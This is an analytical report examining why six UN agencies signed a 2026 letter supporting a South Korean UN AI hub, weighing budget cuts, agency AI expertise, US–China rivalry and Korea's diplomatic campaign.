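The best evidence for the budget explanation is that the head of the ILO, one of the six agencies, was openly considering other host cities because the agency was short of money. This was almost ten months before the letter, and before any Korean minister had publicly proposed a UN AI headquarters. But the cities the ILO head named were Turin, Budapest, Bonn, Doha and Pretoria. The ILO was willing to move but, as far as anyone has reported, did not consider South Korea until South Korea approached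 it.

UN80 could have counted for or against the hub. Reformers want agencies to pool their work, as they would on a shared AI platform, but they are also trying to simplify the UN system, and a new institution with its own site, director and staff adds to it. An AI hub would also be mostly new work, so it would not save money in the way that moving existing work to a cheaper city does once the Geneva lease ends.

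### Does a shortage of money make a hub more attractive?

The effect of the US withdrawal and the budget crisis depends on whether the hub would save an agency more than it costs. In an invented example, an agency sends five specialists to South Korea and goes on paying their salaries. Moving them, their travel and cover for their old duties cost $300,000 a year, while free offices save $100,000, so the hub costs the agency $200,000 a year. Its director might accept that in a good year but would struggle to defend it while cutting 120 posts. If the host also takes over two of the five salaries, worth $400,000, the agency is $200,000 a year better off, and the worse its finances, the more it should want the arrangement. Whether financial pressure makes the hub more or less attractive therefore depends on terms that nobody had agreed in March.

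Both agencies responded to the crisis with cuts. In early 2025 the WHO restricted travel to save $70 million, froze some purchases, renegotiated contracts and left the posts of retiring staff empty. The ILO froze hiring and non-essential travel. A joint venture some 9,000 kilometres from Geneva needs travel and staff, both of which the agencies had restricted. The ILO did plan one new venture, a global service centre, according to IndustriALL, but that was part of a reorganisation meant to contain costs.

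The ILO also tried to recover the unpaid US dues. *UN labour agency freezes US official's appointment over unpaid dues* (Le Poidevin and Farge, 2026), a Reuters report, describes how the ILO withdrew the appointment of a US official, Sheng Li, as deputy director-general and told Washington that the post depended on payment. Diplomats said that the ILO wanted at least $50 million. The report lists other remedies under consideration, including moving staff to cheaper countries, but does not mention the Korean hub among them. The episode also weakens the idea that agency heads kept quiet about money in Seoul only out of fear of the United States, because the ILO was confronting the US government in public within two weeks of the ceremony.

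A Korean contribution would be an awkward replacement for American dues because it would have to be spent on the AI hub, whereas an agency can spend dues on whatever its members have approved, including ordinary salaries. At the end of March 2025 the WHO's base budget was 96 per cent funded on paper, yet it forecast a shortfall of $317 million in salaries, half of it at headquarters, because donors had tied so much of the money to particular purposes. The problem then grew worse, and the Center for Global Development found that the most tightly earmarked gifts had come to make up 91 per cent of the WHO's voluntary contributions, while dues covered only 17 per cent of its base budget. Another earmarked gift might pay for AI specialists whom the WHO could no longer afford, but it would not pay for staff in other fields, such as malaria experts in Geneva.

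The budget explanation may fit agencies that depend on project grants, such as the WFP and UNDP, better than the two agencies whose losses are best documented. Such agencies are used to working with earmarked money, and a Korean grant for AI tools in food aid would look much like the grants they already manage. However, the only sum on record by April was a small one for choosing a site, so no agency could have signed to close a budget gap that spring.

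A shortage of money can explain why no agency refused to sign the letter. It committed them to no spending, and signing gave them a chance to find out what South Korea would offer, which was worth more to an agency short of money than to a well-funded one. But a well-funded agency would also have had little reason to refuse, so we can't tell from the signatures how much the crisis mattered.

### The ITU and the bodies that did not sign

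The ITU signed the same letter as the ILO and the WHO and sent its secretary-general to Seoul in May, although it had suffered nothing like the US exit from the WHO. The United States was still a member of the ITU, and still arguing about its policy in Doha, months after the letter. An agency evidently did not need to lose its largest member to want a part in the hub, and the ITU's wish to promote its AI programme was a sufficient reason.

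Continued US membership does not prove that the ITU's finances were healthy, because the United States also remained a member of the ILO while running up its debt. Comparing the six agencies also cannot show whether differences in funding affected the decision to sign, since all six signed.

Organisations outside the six allow a partial comparison. UNESCO had a financial motive, because it was losing the United States as a member, as the WHO was. It also had an interest in the subject, having produced a global agreement on the ethics of AI in 2021, but it did not sign in March. UN Women and the UN Population Fund, which were on the list of 66 and stood to lose American grants, did not sign either. South Korea may never have asked them. If so, the March signatories reflect Seoul's invitations more than the agencies' need for money.

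## Did the agencies lack AI expertise?

The six agencies did have AI experts, contrary to the Korean officials' account in Asia Business Daily. By the time of the letter, the WFP was using AI to map storm damage, the ITU had long been writing AI standards, and UNDP had a unit with AI in its name. It is harder to say whether they had enough experts.

An agency can be short of AI expertise in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. It may employ no specialists, so someone has to lend or train them. Its specialists may work apart from those at other agencies, so that several teams build the same thing, and the remedy is to connect them. Or it may have capable people but too little money to hire more or to rent the computers they need.

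### What each agency had by early 2026

The WFP's tools are the best documented. Its *Global Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2027* lists 21 of them. A few are commercial products, such as Microsoft's Copilot, but others required specialist work. HungerMap Live forecasts food insecurity up to 60 days ahead, and SKAI finds damaged buildings in satellite images. The WFP also openly acknowledged its weaknesses. A 2024 assessment put it at the second level of a maturity scale, "Experimenting", and the agency hoped to reach the fourth within three years. It had not yet set up the specialist teams meant to validate its models and manage their risks.

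IOM reports having nine people in a central AI team, 22 "technical champions" who turn training into working tools, and 56 trainers, for a total of 87 people in 45 countries. These figures are undated, so they may be from after the letter. IOM has also trained more than 5,000 people, but a foundation course in using AI does not make them specialists. *Leading AI for migration. Responsibly. At scale*, which outlines IOM's strategy for 2026–2028, presents the small central team as a deliberate choice, with the team setting standards and supplying the platform while colleagues in the field build what they need.

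The best sign that the IOM has AI expertise is that others pay for it. According to the UN AI Resource Hub's *International Organization for Migration*, the IOM is advising four Belgian migration agencies in an EU-funded project and testing AI search tools with two of them.

Robert Opp, UNDP's chief digital officer, directs its Digital, AI and Innovation Hub. Smith (2026), in *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises*, reports that UNDP had used AI to predict natural disasters for some years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. According to the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Report on the Operational Use of AI in the UN System* (2024), UNDP teams can build a prototype in about two weeks in a sandbox (a protected test environment), then hand it over for longer development. UNDP's iVerify tool combines machine learning with human fact-checkers to find false claims,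 especially during elections. UNDP's *Ensuring positive, people-focused futures through AI* lists Honduras, Kenya, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia among the countries that have used it.

ITU has published more than 180 AI standards, on subjects such as running networks, saving energy and checking whether media content is authentic. Companies and governments send many of the people who draft ITU standards, so the agency knows where to find engineers, though it may not employ many in Geneva.

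The ILO knew more about AI's effects than about building it. In September 2024 it opened an Observatory on AI and Work in the Digital Economy, which covers algorithmic management (software that assigns and monitors work), digital platforms and workers' data, according to Digital Watch's *International Labour Organization*. But its training centre had also developed an AI tool, AnswerMate, which retrieves relevant documents before composing an answer. At an ILO innovation day in March 2026, the month of the letter, the agency's chief technology officer and chief digital officer were scheduled to present AI pilots, and its chief interpreter was scheduled to present AI speech translation (ILO).

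The WHO comes closest of the six to the officials' description, but it doesn't fit it either. According to AI for Good's *World Health Organization (WHO)*, its members adopted a resolution on digital health in 2018 and later a 2020–2025 strategy that stresses AI. A WHO team helps countries use AI in health care. But several of the tools credited to the WHO are joint work with UN Global Pulse, the UN Secretary-General's innovation lab. The WHO's main programme in the field, the Global Initiative on AI for Health, is also a joint venture, with the ITU and the UN's intellectual property agency. The WHO's expertise was in judging and guiding the use of AI, and it often relied on others for engineering.

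### What it takes to run one tool

The WFP's damage-mapping tool, DEEP, shows which skills are scarce. After a cyclone or flood, a crew flies drones over the area, and software combines the photographs into a map. A trained model then marks each building as damaged or undamaged, and the WFP uses the resulting heat map to decide where to send help first. In one flood, according to a WFP account on ReliefWeb, this took hours, while assessing the images by hand could take weeks. The agency has used DEEP in Mozambique, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic.

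People first had to label the pictures used to train the model, and students at Eduardo Mondlane University in Mozambique did some of this work. A data scientist then trained the model on the labelled pictures. Training takes powerful processors for a limited time. Running the finished model takes much less computing, but the model has to work quickly and sometimes with a poor connection. Other staff maintain the software, get permission to fly and check the results on the ground.

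Checking a model matters because it may work well in one place and fail in another. Suppose a storm has damaged 1,000 of a city's 10,000 buildings. A model that flags 90 per cent of the damaged buildings and 5 per cent of the sound ones will raise 900 correct alarms and 450 false ones, so a third of its alarms are false. In a second city with different roofs, it might flag 15 per cent of the sound buildings. If the other figures were the same, it would raise 1,350 false alarms, 60 per cent of the total. An agency that relied on those results would send many of its teams to undamaged buildings.

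These figures are invented to illustrate a real problem. The developers of PulseSatellite, a satellite-image tool that UN Global Pulse worked on with the WHO, say that analysts can adapt its models to new settings, but that this sometimes takes a lot of manual work (UN AI Resource Hub's *World Health Organization*). A shared hub could help by employing people to test and retrain models before they are deployed. The WFP wanted a validation team but did not yet have one. A hub in South Korea couldn't replace the drone crew in Mozambique or the people who know the buildings there.

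Hunger forecasting depends even more on knowledge outside AI. The newest version of HungerMap Live draws on more than 300 analysts and dozens of partners for data from over 50 countries, according to the United Nations' *New food alert platform helps humanitarians combat hunger*. DevelopmentAid's *In Somalia, AI is helping deliver food to hungry families* reports that the platform helps the WFP place supplies there before conditions get worse, but that the agency still cannot reach all six million hungry people in the country. More AI engineers might improve the forecast, but the WFP would still need money for food.

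### Services the agencies already shared

Before South Korea proposed its platform, the agencies had four shared arrangements for AI, and none of them needed a new headquarters.

The UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI dates from October 2020. Its members, more than 50 UN bodies, exchange information, align their policies and work together on training for governments. The ITU and UNESCO jointly run its secretariat, according to ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*. As a committee, it can tell the IOM about a useful WFP tool, but it has no engineers of its own to adapt the tool.

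The working group's main product is the UN AI Resource Hub, an online catalogue that UNDP, the ITU and UNESCO built and launched on 15 December 2025. ITU's *UN working group launches new AI resource hub* says the catalogue covers more than 750 initiatives from over 50 UN bodies. Among the signatories' pages on the hub, *International Telecommunication Union* lists 70 activities, *International Labour Organization* lists 55 and *World Food Programme* lists 23. The IOM also has 23, and the WHO has 11.

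Those counts are a poor measure of expertise, because a research paper, a workshop and a working tool each count as one activity. The ILO has more than twice as many entries as the WFP, but many of the ILO's seem to be studies and courses. The catalogue also has small editing mistakes. An IOM entry still contains a note to confirm a contact address, and the front page of the UN AI Resource Hub has shown an ITU training project under the name of the food and agriculture agency, FAO. The catalogue helps people find a project, but they would have to ask the developers whether the project works.

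The ITU's AI for Good programme brings people together at a yearly summit. It also runs an online community, webinars and machine-learning competitions, some of them with other UN bodies. Companies present their work too, including Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and ZTE in 2024. An agency can find a partner through the programme, but it still has to negotiate the contract and supply the staff to manage it.

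The UN International Computing Centre (UNICC) is the arrangement most like the Korean proposal. It provides computing services to UN bodies and other international organisations, set up a data and AI team in 2020, and opened an AI hub for the whole UN system in mid-2025. UNICC's *A New Artificial Intelligence Hub to Accelerate AI Deployment Across the UN* (2025) lists four services: technical advice, components that several agencies can reuse, tools made for a single agency, and training. The hub also offers a sandbox and private models for sensitive data. UNICC introduced a private cloud for international organisations the same year, and at least one signatory, the IOM, already used its automation services (UNICC).

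UNICC had announced something very similar to the Korean plan's joint platform more than eight months before the letter. The Korean officials were therefore wrong that the UN had overlooked this part of the plan, unless South Korea was offering something that UNICC could not.

### Scattered specialists

In a December 2024 report, the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination warned that agencies risked duplicating each other's AI projects if they kept working in isolation. It recommended sharing knowledge and pooling technical staff, and saw a common interest in joint agreements with suppliers. Its task force had consulted the agencies about their work, and WFP staff co-chaired UN work on AI, so the report reflected the views of people inside the UN system who had no stake in a Korean bid. They did have some interest in recommending more coordination, because coordination was their job.

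UN bodies reported 406 AI projects in 2023 and 729 in 2024, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), though some of the 80 per cent rise may come from better reporting. Sameer Chauhan, who heads UNICC, told Smith that "very few end up achieving the outcomes we thought they would". He benefits from saying so because he sells a shared service, but the refugee agency's experience is consistent with his claim. By late 2024 it had about 30 proofs of concept and more than 60 ideas for generative AI, but only eight uses in production.

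Some of the agencies' AI tools overlap. The IOM's office in Cameroon has a chatbot called Kundar that answers staff questions about personnel, finance and procurement. The WFP has Ask MSD for questions about its management services and a separate chatbot for security advice. Both organisations need to protect private data and check for made-up answers. The WFP wrote that its AI practices were often "siloed" within the agency, which a hub for six agencies would not fix. Its chief data officer, Magan Naidoo, told Smith that the agency was moving towards building a tool once and using it many times.

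Pooling makes the most sense for specialists whom each agency needs only occasionally. Suppose each of the six agencies needs an expert in satellite images for two months a year, and an expert costs $200,000 a year. Six separate posts would cost $1.2 million, and each expert would spend ten months of the year on other work. One shared expert could do all twelve months of work for $200,000. The agencies might want two experts in case two disasters strike at once, but that would still save $800,000. Pooling would not save money in this way on people an agency needs every day, such as those who maintain its databases.

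Agencies can also pool their work without relocating staff. The WFP lists among its tools a personnel chatbot, UNify HR, that came out of cooperation between UN agencies. For reusable software, a shared code library and someone responsible for maintaining it may be enough. A Korean hub could help most by doing the maintenance that nobody else was paying for. It could also scatter the agencies' work further if it added yet another catalogue, sandbox and training course.

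### Too few people and too little computing

The agencies were also short of money. Naidoo said that donor funding was "reducing all the time" and that the WFP was still working through a backlog of AI cases. In its strategy, the WFP said its sandbox needed access to more cloud providers and further investment before staff could make full use of it. It also said AI specialists were particularly hard to hire because demand for them was so high, and it planned to attract them with its humanitarian mission. That may work for some, but an agency cutting staff elsewhere was in a poor position to compete on pay.

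The IOM's nine central staff had to serve trainees in more than 130 countries. A vacancy in its data and AI governance department is one example of how such an agency fills gaps. The work included keeping the IOM's register of AI systems and looking for risky or unapproved tools, but the contract was a consultancy for an initial six months, and any offer depended on funding (IOM). The funding clause may be routine in IOM vacancies. The short contract matters more, because the person who learns which systems are risky may leave before the next review.

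A shared hub could relieve this shortage only if someone other than the agencies paid for its engineers and computers. The value of the engineering service later planned for the hub therefore depends on who pays the engineers' salaries.

### Could the agencies have bought the expertise?

The agencies already had AI tools for much of their office work. Chauhan said that UN organisations had at least Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini, and Anusha Dandapani, who runs UNICC's AI hub, thinks such tools can deliver quick results for many internal tasks. The need for specialists was also falling for simpler work. The ITU was introducing a scheme that gives staff up to eight working hours a month to develop ideas and collaborate, and its chief information officer hoped staff would soon automate routine work without the IT department. At an IOM hackathon in the Netherlands, a participant who had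 never used AI or written code helped to build a tool for counsellors who assist migrants returning home.

Companies and research institutes had helped with harder problems too. The WFP worked with Google, Microsoft, the German space agency and CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose staff contributed methods for spotting anomalies and assessing damage. The WFP expected private partners to give it access to scarce skills. Microsoft joined the IOM in a project to predict how climate change will displace people (IOM).

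Buying AI has limits, especially for the agencies' most sensitive work. The WFP photographs people who receive aid and already works with a service that uses the pictures to find their records, and the IOM keeps data on migrants who may be fleeing a government. Dandapani said that high-stakes decisions and very sensitive data may call for more than an off-the-shelf product. Even when it buys, an agency needs some expertise of its own to judge a supplier's accuracy figures and notice when a contract will make it costly to leave. The WFP wanted systems that would not tie it to one vendor. South Korea could offer an alternative to American cloud companies, but a hub that ran on one Korean company's models would create the same dependence.

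Those limits apply much less to UNICC, which belongs to the UN system and has private models and its own cloud. If the agencies had lacked only expertise, they could have gone there. But UNICC charges for its services, and an agency that can't afford specialists may not be able to afford UNICC either. Such an agency would still welcome an engineer paid by South Korea, but it would then have turned to South Korea more for the salary than for the expertise.

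## Was there a gap in global AI governance amid US–China rivalry?

When the six agencies signed the letter in March 2026, the UN had no binding rules on AI and no body to enforce any. It still has neither, so Park Tae-woong was right that there was a gap. But South Korea's hub is meant to help poorer countries use AI, not to make rules, and the United States and China were already offering help of their own.

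Park's third explanation is, in effect, that the two leading AI powers will not accept each other's rules, so UN bodies look to a third country. The two powers do dominate the field. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. All other countries, including South Korea, share the remaining 10 per cent, so rules that both powers ignored would not affect most of this computing power.

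It doesn't follow that a third country can help, because the two governments object to different things.

### Washington's objection is to global rules

The Trump administration opposes global rules on AI, whoever writes them. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a UN debate that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally, Axios (2025) reported. In a statement to the General Assembly's committee on disarmament the same year, the US government called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". In New Delhi in February 2026, a month before the letter, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to the White House text, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He complained that forums such as the UN's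 new Global Dialogue on AI Governance maintained an atmosphere of fear.

Rivalry with China is part of the reason. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, as the Washington think tank CSIS notes in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes a passage of the plan in which the administration complains that Chinese companies tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. But in the same passage the administration also objects to burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and those objections would remain even if China were not involved.

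The ITU had encountered this attitude before it signed the letter. At its development conference in Baku in November 2025, the US delegation pulled out of several working groups and asked the agency to go "back to basics", meaning telecommunications. According to Alais, the delegation also warned against expanding the ITU's mandate, particularly when money was short.

Moving the work to South Korea would not overcome US objections to global AI rules, because rules that UN agencies drafted there would be just as global as rules drafted in Geneva. South Korea could avoid those objections only by hosting work that Washington doesn't regard as governance.

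In New Delhi, Kratsios said developing countries face two extra barriers to adopting AI, a lack of finance and a lack of technical skill. He announced American programmes to address both, including a new World Bank fund and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers. In June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told an audience in Washington that the administration was still discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, physical infrastructure and deepfakes.

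The Trump administration has not changed its position on AI rules. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that US documents would now call AI "super intelligence", and he promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). He called international control a "globalist scheme" (CNA, *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight*, 2026).

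### China's organisation in Shanghai

The Chinese government says it wants the UN at the centre of global AI governance. In July 2026 its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, told the first Global Dialogue that the UN should be the main channel and capacity-building the focus, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. (Capacity-building is the UN's term for training people and building up institutions.) He added that nobody should force countries to choose sides over whose AI products they use.

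China has also set up an organisation outside the UN, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted it on 1 November that year at the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xi's campaign may have spurred officials in Seoul, though South Korea's finance minister had already called for a UN AI headquarters by then. The campaign is not evidence of the agencies' motives.

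Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more soon joined. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a report from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa among the members, but not the United States or South Korea. A council makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out. In early August the members had still not settled who would lead it.

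WAICO's first priority is capacity-building, which would also be the hub's first priority. At the launch, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to an AI-generated summary by Caixin Global (2026).

If the agencies were looking for an alternative to WAICO in March, they were early. No country had formally announced before July that it would join, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres later attended the signing, and the founding agreement allows the council to admit intergovernmental organisations as observers. A UN agency could therefore work with both Shanghai and South Korea.

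Governments can also deal with both sides. Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO, and in June it joined Pax Silica, a US-led partnership to secure supply chains for chips and AI. This is only one example, but it weakens the argument for a third-country host, which depends on the rivalry forcing other countries to choose a side.

### The two powers talk to each other directly

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). During Xi's state visit in September, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*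 (2026).

Washington would accept little more than this. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

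These meetings all came after the letter, so they can't show what the agencies expected in March. They are still relevant to whether a third country could broker rules between the two powers. So far Washington and Beijing have not needed a broker, and they have agreed on very little.

### What the UN had already built

The General Assembly created two bodies for AI governance in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Member states had committed to both a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy.

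The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region, who serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments or employers. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The panel has a three-year term and reports every year. *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out in July, more than three months after the letter.

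According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lagged behind. At that rate, capacity grows three- to eightfold between annual reports. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought that would politicise the evidence. The panel can therefore warn governments that methods of control are falling behind, but it can't tell them how to respond or require them to act.

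The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others discuss such findings. At its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, all 193 UN member states had a seat and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 60 ministers attended. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. Delegates discussed AI's opportunities, the divide between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights.

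The session's two co-chairs wrote a non-binding summary, in which they saw views converging in four areas. Two of the shared views were that countries need the capacity to use and shape AI, not just access to it, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine who benefits (UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The next session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Participants in a Brookings discussion pointed out that the General Assembly has authorised only that one further meeting.

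The ITU, one of the six signatories, hardly needed South Korea to have a place in AI governance. It helps run the Dialogue and shares the Dialogue's secretariat with Guterres's office, the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO, according to a United Nations (2026) press release. It also coordinated the preparations, as ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* describes. These included six months of consultations before the July session, so the ITU was probably working on the UN's own governance forum when it signed the Korean letter. In July it also launched the AI for Good Global Commission, which brings heads of state together with executives from companies such as Nvidia and Amazon.

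On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed Cha Ji-hoon, South Korea's ambassador to the UN, as co-chair of the Dialogue's 2027 session alongside Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis (The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026)). Cha Ji-hoon is a different person from Cha Ji-ho, the member of parliament who led the hub negotiations.

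The appointment came seven months after the letter and cannot explain it. The hub campaign may have raised South Korea's profile and helped Cha get the post, but nobody has reported this, and the job doesn't usually require such a campaign. The co-chairs in 2026 were the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, neither a major AI power. Cha will lead the preparations with Williams, which gives him some influence over what governments discuss but no power to make rules.

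### Rules, and the means to follow them

The UN has no binding, enforceable rules for AI, and it is unlikely to get them while the United States refuses to take part. A global rule might, for example, bar hospitals from using an AI tool to look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays until the health ministry has measured how many cases the tool misses among local patients. States would have to negotiate and accept that rule, and some body would have to check that ministries obeyed it and penalize those that didn't.

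A ministry that wanted to obey the rule might not have the means to test enough people. If the tool misses about 10 per cent of tuberculosis cases, measuring the local figure to within three percentage points at 95 per cent confidence requires about 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² ≈ 384 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. If 2 per cent of the people who come for X-rays have the disease, the ministry must test about 19,000 people to find that many patients. This takes laboratories, statisticians and money. In a country without them, the rule would either keep a useful tool out of hospitals or be ignored.

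Urvashi Aneja, who runs the Indian research studio Digital Futures Lab, told the Dialogue that the lack of oversight capacity is one of the least-discussed divides in AI. According to the ITU's account, developing countries need help evaluating AI systems, setting standards for buying them and reporting incidents.

Governments also asked for capacity-building. They were the only group to rank it first in the consultations before the Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Most other groups, such as companies and civil society, put safety first. Governments approve UN agencies' budgets, so an agency head in March had good reason to think they would welcome a project to help countries use AI.

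In the month the agencies signed, there was a shortage of practical help, and the UN's plans to pay for more of it were at an early stage. Guterres told governments at the launch of the panel's report that he would "soon" propose ways to help them build capacity (United Nations (2026)). According to Caixin Global, he said in Shanghai two weeks later that more than 20 countries had joined a UN network for this purpose and that the UN would soon propose a fund for AI development.

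### The hub's place below the summits

The joint vision of May 2026 gave the hub almost entirely practical tasks. A hub that did them well could help the imaginary health ministry run its test, but it could not get other governments to agree to the rule.

The vision mentions technical standards and guidelines, so the hub might influence rules indirectly by preparing drafts or testing whether a standard works. It would have no authority to adopt ILO conventions or ITU standards, because those decisions rest with the agencies' members. Governments vote on ILO conventions at the ILO's annual conference, and a convention binds only the states that ratify it. ITU standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law.

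Breeze in Busan came to a similar view in March, before the hub had any agreed tasks. Its commentary places the hub "below summit diplomacy but above national fragmentation" and cites the mix of signatories as evidence. It argues that a bid built around one technical agency would have looked like a search for prestige, whereas including agencies for labour, health, food aid and migration suggests practical work. That is a fair reading of South Korea's plan, but not of what the agencies wanted, because South Korea chose which ones to approach.

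A gap in rule-making does not explain the choice of signatories well. The WFP fits that explanation least, because its AI policies apply only to itself. UNDP and the IOM also mostly run programmes. The ITU, the ILO and the WHO write standards or guidance for others, but through procedures they already have. The UN's digital office and UNESCO, which help to run the Dialogue, would have been more obvious partners for rule-making than the WFP, but they did not sign in March.

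The rivalry could still have affected whose help the agencies were willing to use. American help comes with American products. Kratsios presented the new finance as a way for developing countries to "import the American AI stack", meaning everything from chips to applications. Chinese help increasingly comes through an organisation based in Shanghai, and SESEC leaves open whether that organisation's members will adopt Chinese-led standards. An agency that trains civil servants in both camps might well prefer tools that don't tie it to either. Cha Ji-ho's office said something close to this about sharing data safely, but no agency has confirmed such a preference.

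This version of the argument is stronger than the one about rules, but the agencies already had a place that belonged to neither power, the UN's own computing centre. The centre lacked a government willing to pay for the agencies to use it. If South Korea attracted the agencies because it would pay, the rivalry matters only because it made American and Chinese money less welcome.

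## Why South Korea and not another country?

The simplest answer is that South Korea thought of the hub, planned it and took the plan to the agencies. Korean officials say that seven countries competed and that South Korea won with a smaller offer and a better plan. No rival government or UN agency seems to have publicly confirmed that competition.

### Who approached whom

On 12 March 2026, as Prime Minister Kim Min-seok was leaving for the United States, a news agency report in Lokmat Times described the hub as a new proposal by the South Korean government. Five days later in Geneva, Kim outlined his hosting plan to the heads of the ILO, the IOM and the WHO before the signing, according to Diplomacy Beyond. Neither report mentions a UN agency asking South Korea for a site.

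The ILO's director-general, Gilbert Houngbo, also treated the hub as a Korean idea. On 21 May he said he appreciated South Korea's proposal, according to the labour ministry's account in The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Kim Younghoon Proposes Expanded Labor Cooperation in AI Era* (2026). The next day he told President Lee Jae-myung that the ILO was ready to join an initiative "led by Korea", The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Tells ILO Director-General* reports.

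Both remarks reached the public through Korean government spokespeople, who like to present the hub as Korean-led. But a request from the UN would have been even more flattering to Korea, and the officials who described the campaign at length to Asia Business Daily said instead that they had to win the agencies over.

The prime minister's statement of 10 March points slightly the other way. According to MLex's summary, the task force would support South Korea's part in discussions on setting up such a platform within the UN. Some talks may therefore have begun before Kim's trip, perhaps started by Korean diplomats. UN bodies were certainly discussing how to pool their AI work by then, but they did not need a new host country to do so.

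### From an opposition committee to the prime minister

The officials date the idea to 2024, when Lee Jae-myung led the Democratic Party and told Cha Ji-ho, one of its members of parliament, to develop an AI strategy. That November the party created a Future Governance Committee. Cha worked there with Kim Woo-chang, a fellow professor at the science university KAIST who later became the president's AI policy secretary, and the two drafted a plan for an alliance of UN agencies. The party was then in opposition, although Asia Business Daily calls it the ruling party. It gained the presidency when Lee won the June 2025 election.

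Cha was probably working on AI for the party even earlier. AMCHAM Korea's *[Member’s Profile] Cha Jiho*, a profile for the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea that seems to date from August 2024, lists him as chair of the party's special committee on AI strategy. The profile supports the general story but not the part about the UN, which relies on what officials remembered in May 2026, after the hub had become a success. If they remembered correctly, the plan predates Donald Trump's second term and the cuts that came with it.

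The public evidence is stronger from September 2025. South Korea's national committee on AI strategy (국가인공지능전략위원회) first met on 8 September, with a "global AI initiative" already among its twelve fields of work. On 24 September, Lee chaired the Security Council debate on AI described in CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. He also met UN Secretary-General António Guterres. According to the Korean president's office, Guterres praised South Korea for keeping a balanced voice in a divided world.

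Five days after the debate, Finance Minister Koo Yun-cheol called for a UN AI headquarters. He made an industrial case for it, but he also wanted states to register robots, vehicles and other machines that run on AI, and said discussions about this had begun at the UN. In Asia Business Daily's report of the speech, he does not mention any agency that wanted to move or needed help.

At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, which ended on 1 November 2025, leaders agreed to set up an Asia-Pacific AI centre in South Korea. The officials call this agreement the direct catalyst for the UN hub. An APEC official told Asia Business Daily that some countries had objected and that Oh Hyun-joo, a deputy director of South Korea's National Security Office, had negotiated through the night. Kim Woo-chang then proposed bringing in other organisations' AI work. Given Koo's earlier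 speech, the summit probably just made an existing ambition look achievable. The APEC centre remained a separate project, and by July 2026 the government was planning an AI district for it, according to ETNews.

By the time the prime minister's task force met in March 2026, the foreign ministry was arranging meetings, Cha was talking to UN officials he knew, and Oh and Kim Woo-chang were advising from the presidential office. After a late-night call with an agency, Kim Woo-chang would revise the strategy the next morning. On this account, South Korea had spent sixteen months on the plan before anyone signed the letter, so a government that heard of the plan early in 2026 would have had little time to prepare an alternative.

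### Seven bidders and no tender

The officials said the other six competitors were the United States, China, Japan, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India. A senior government official told Asia Business Daily that rivals offered contributions "far more than Korea did". The officials said South Korea was also at a disadvantage because American and European staff preferred to work in Western countries. They said the two-stage plan, a joint platform followed by each agency's own projects, made up for both problems.

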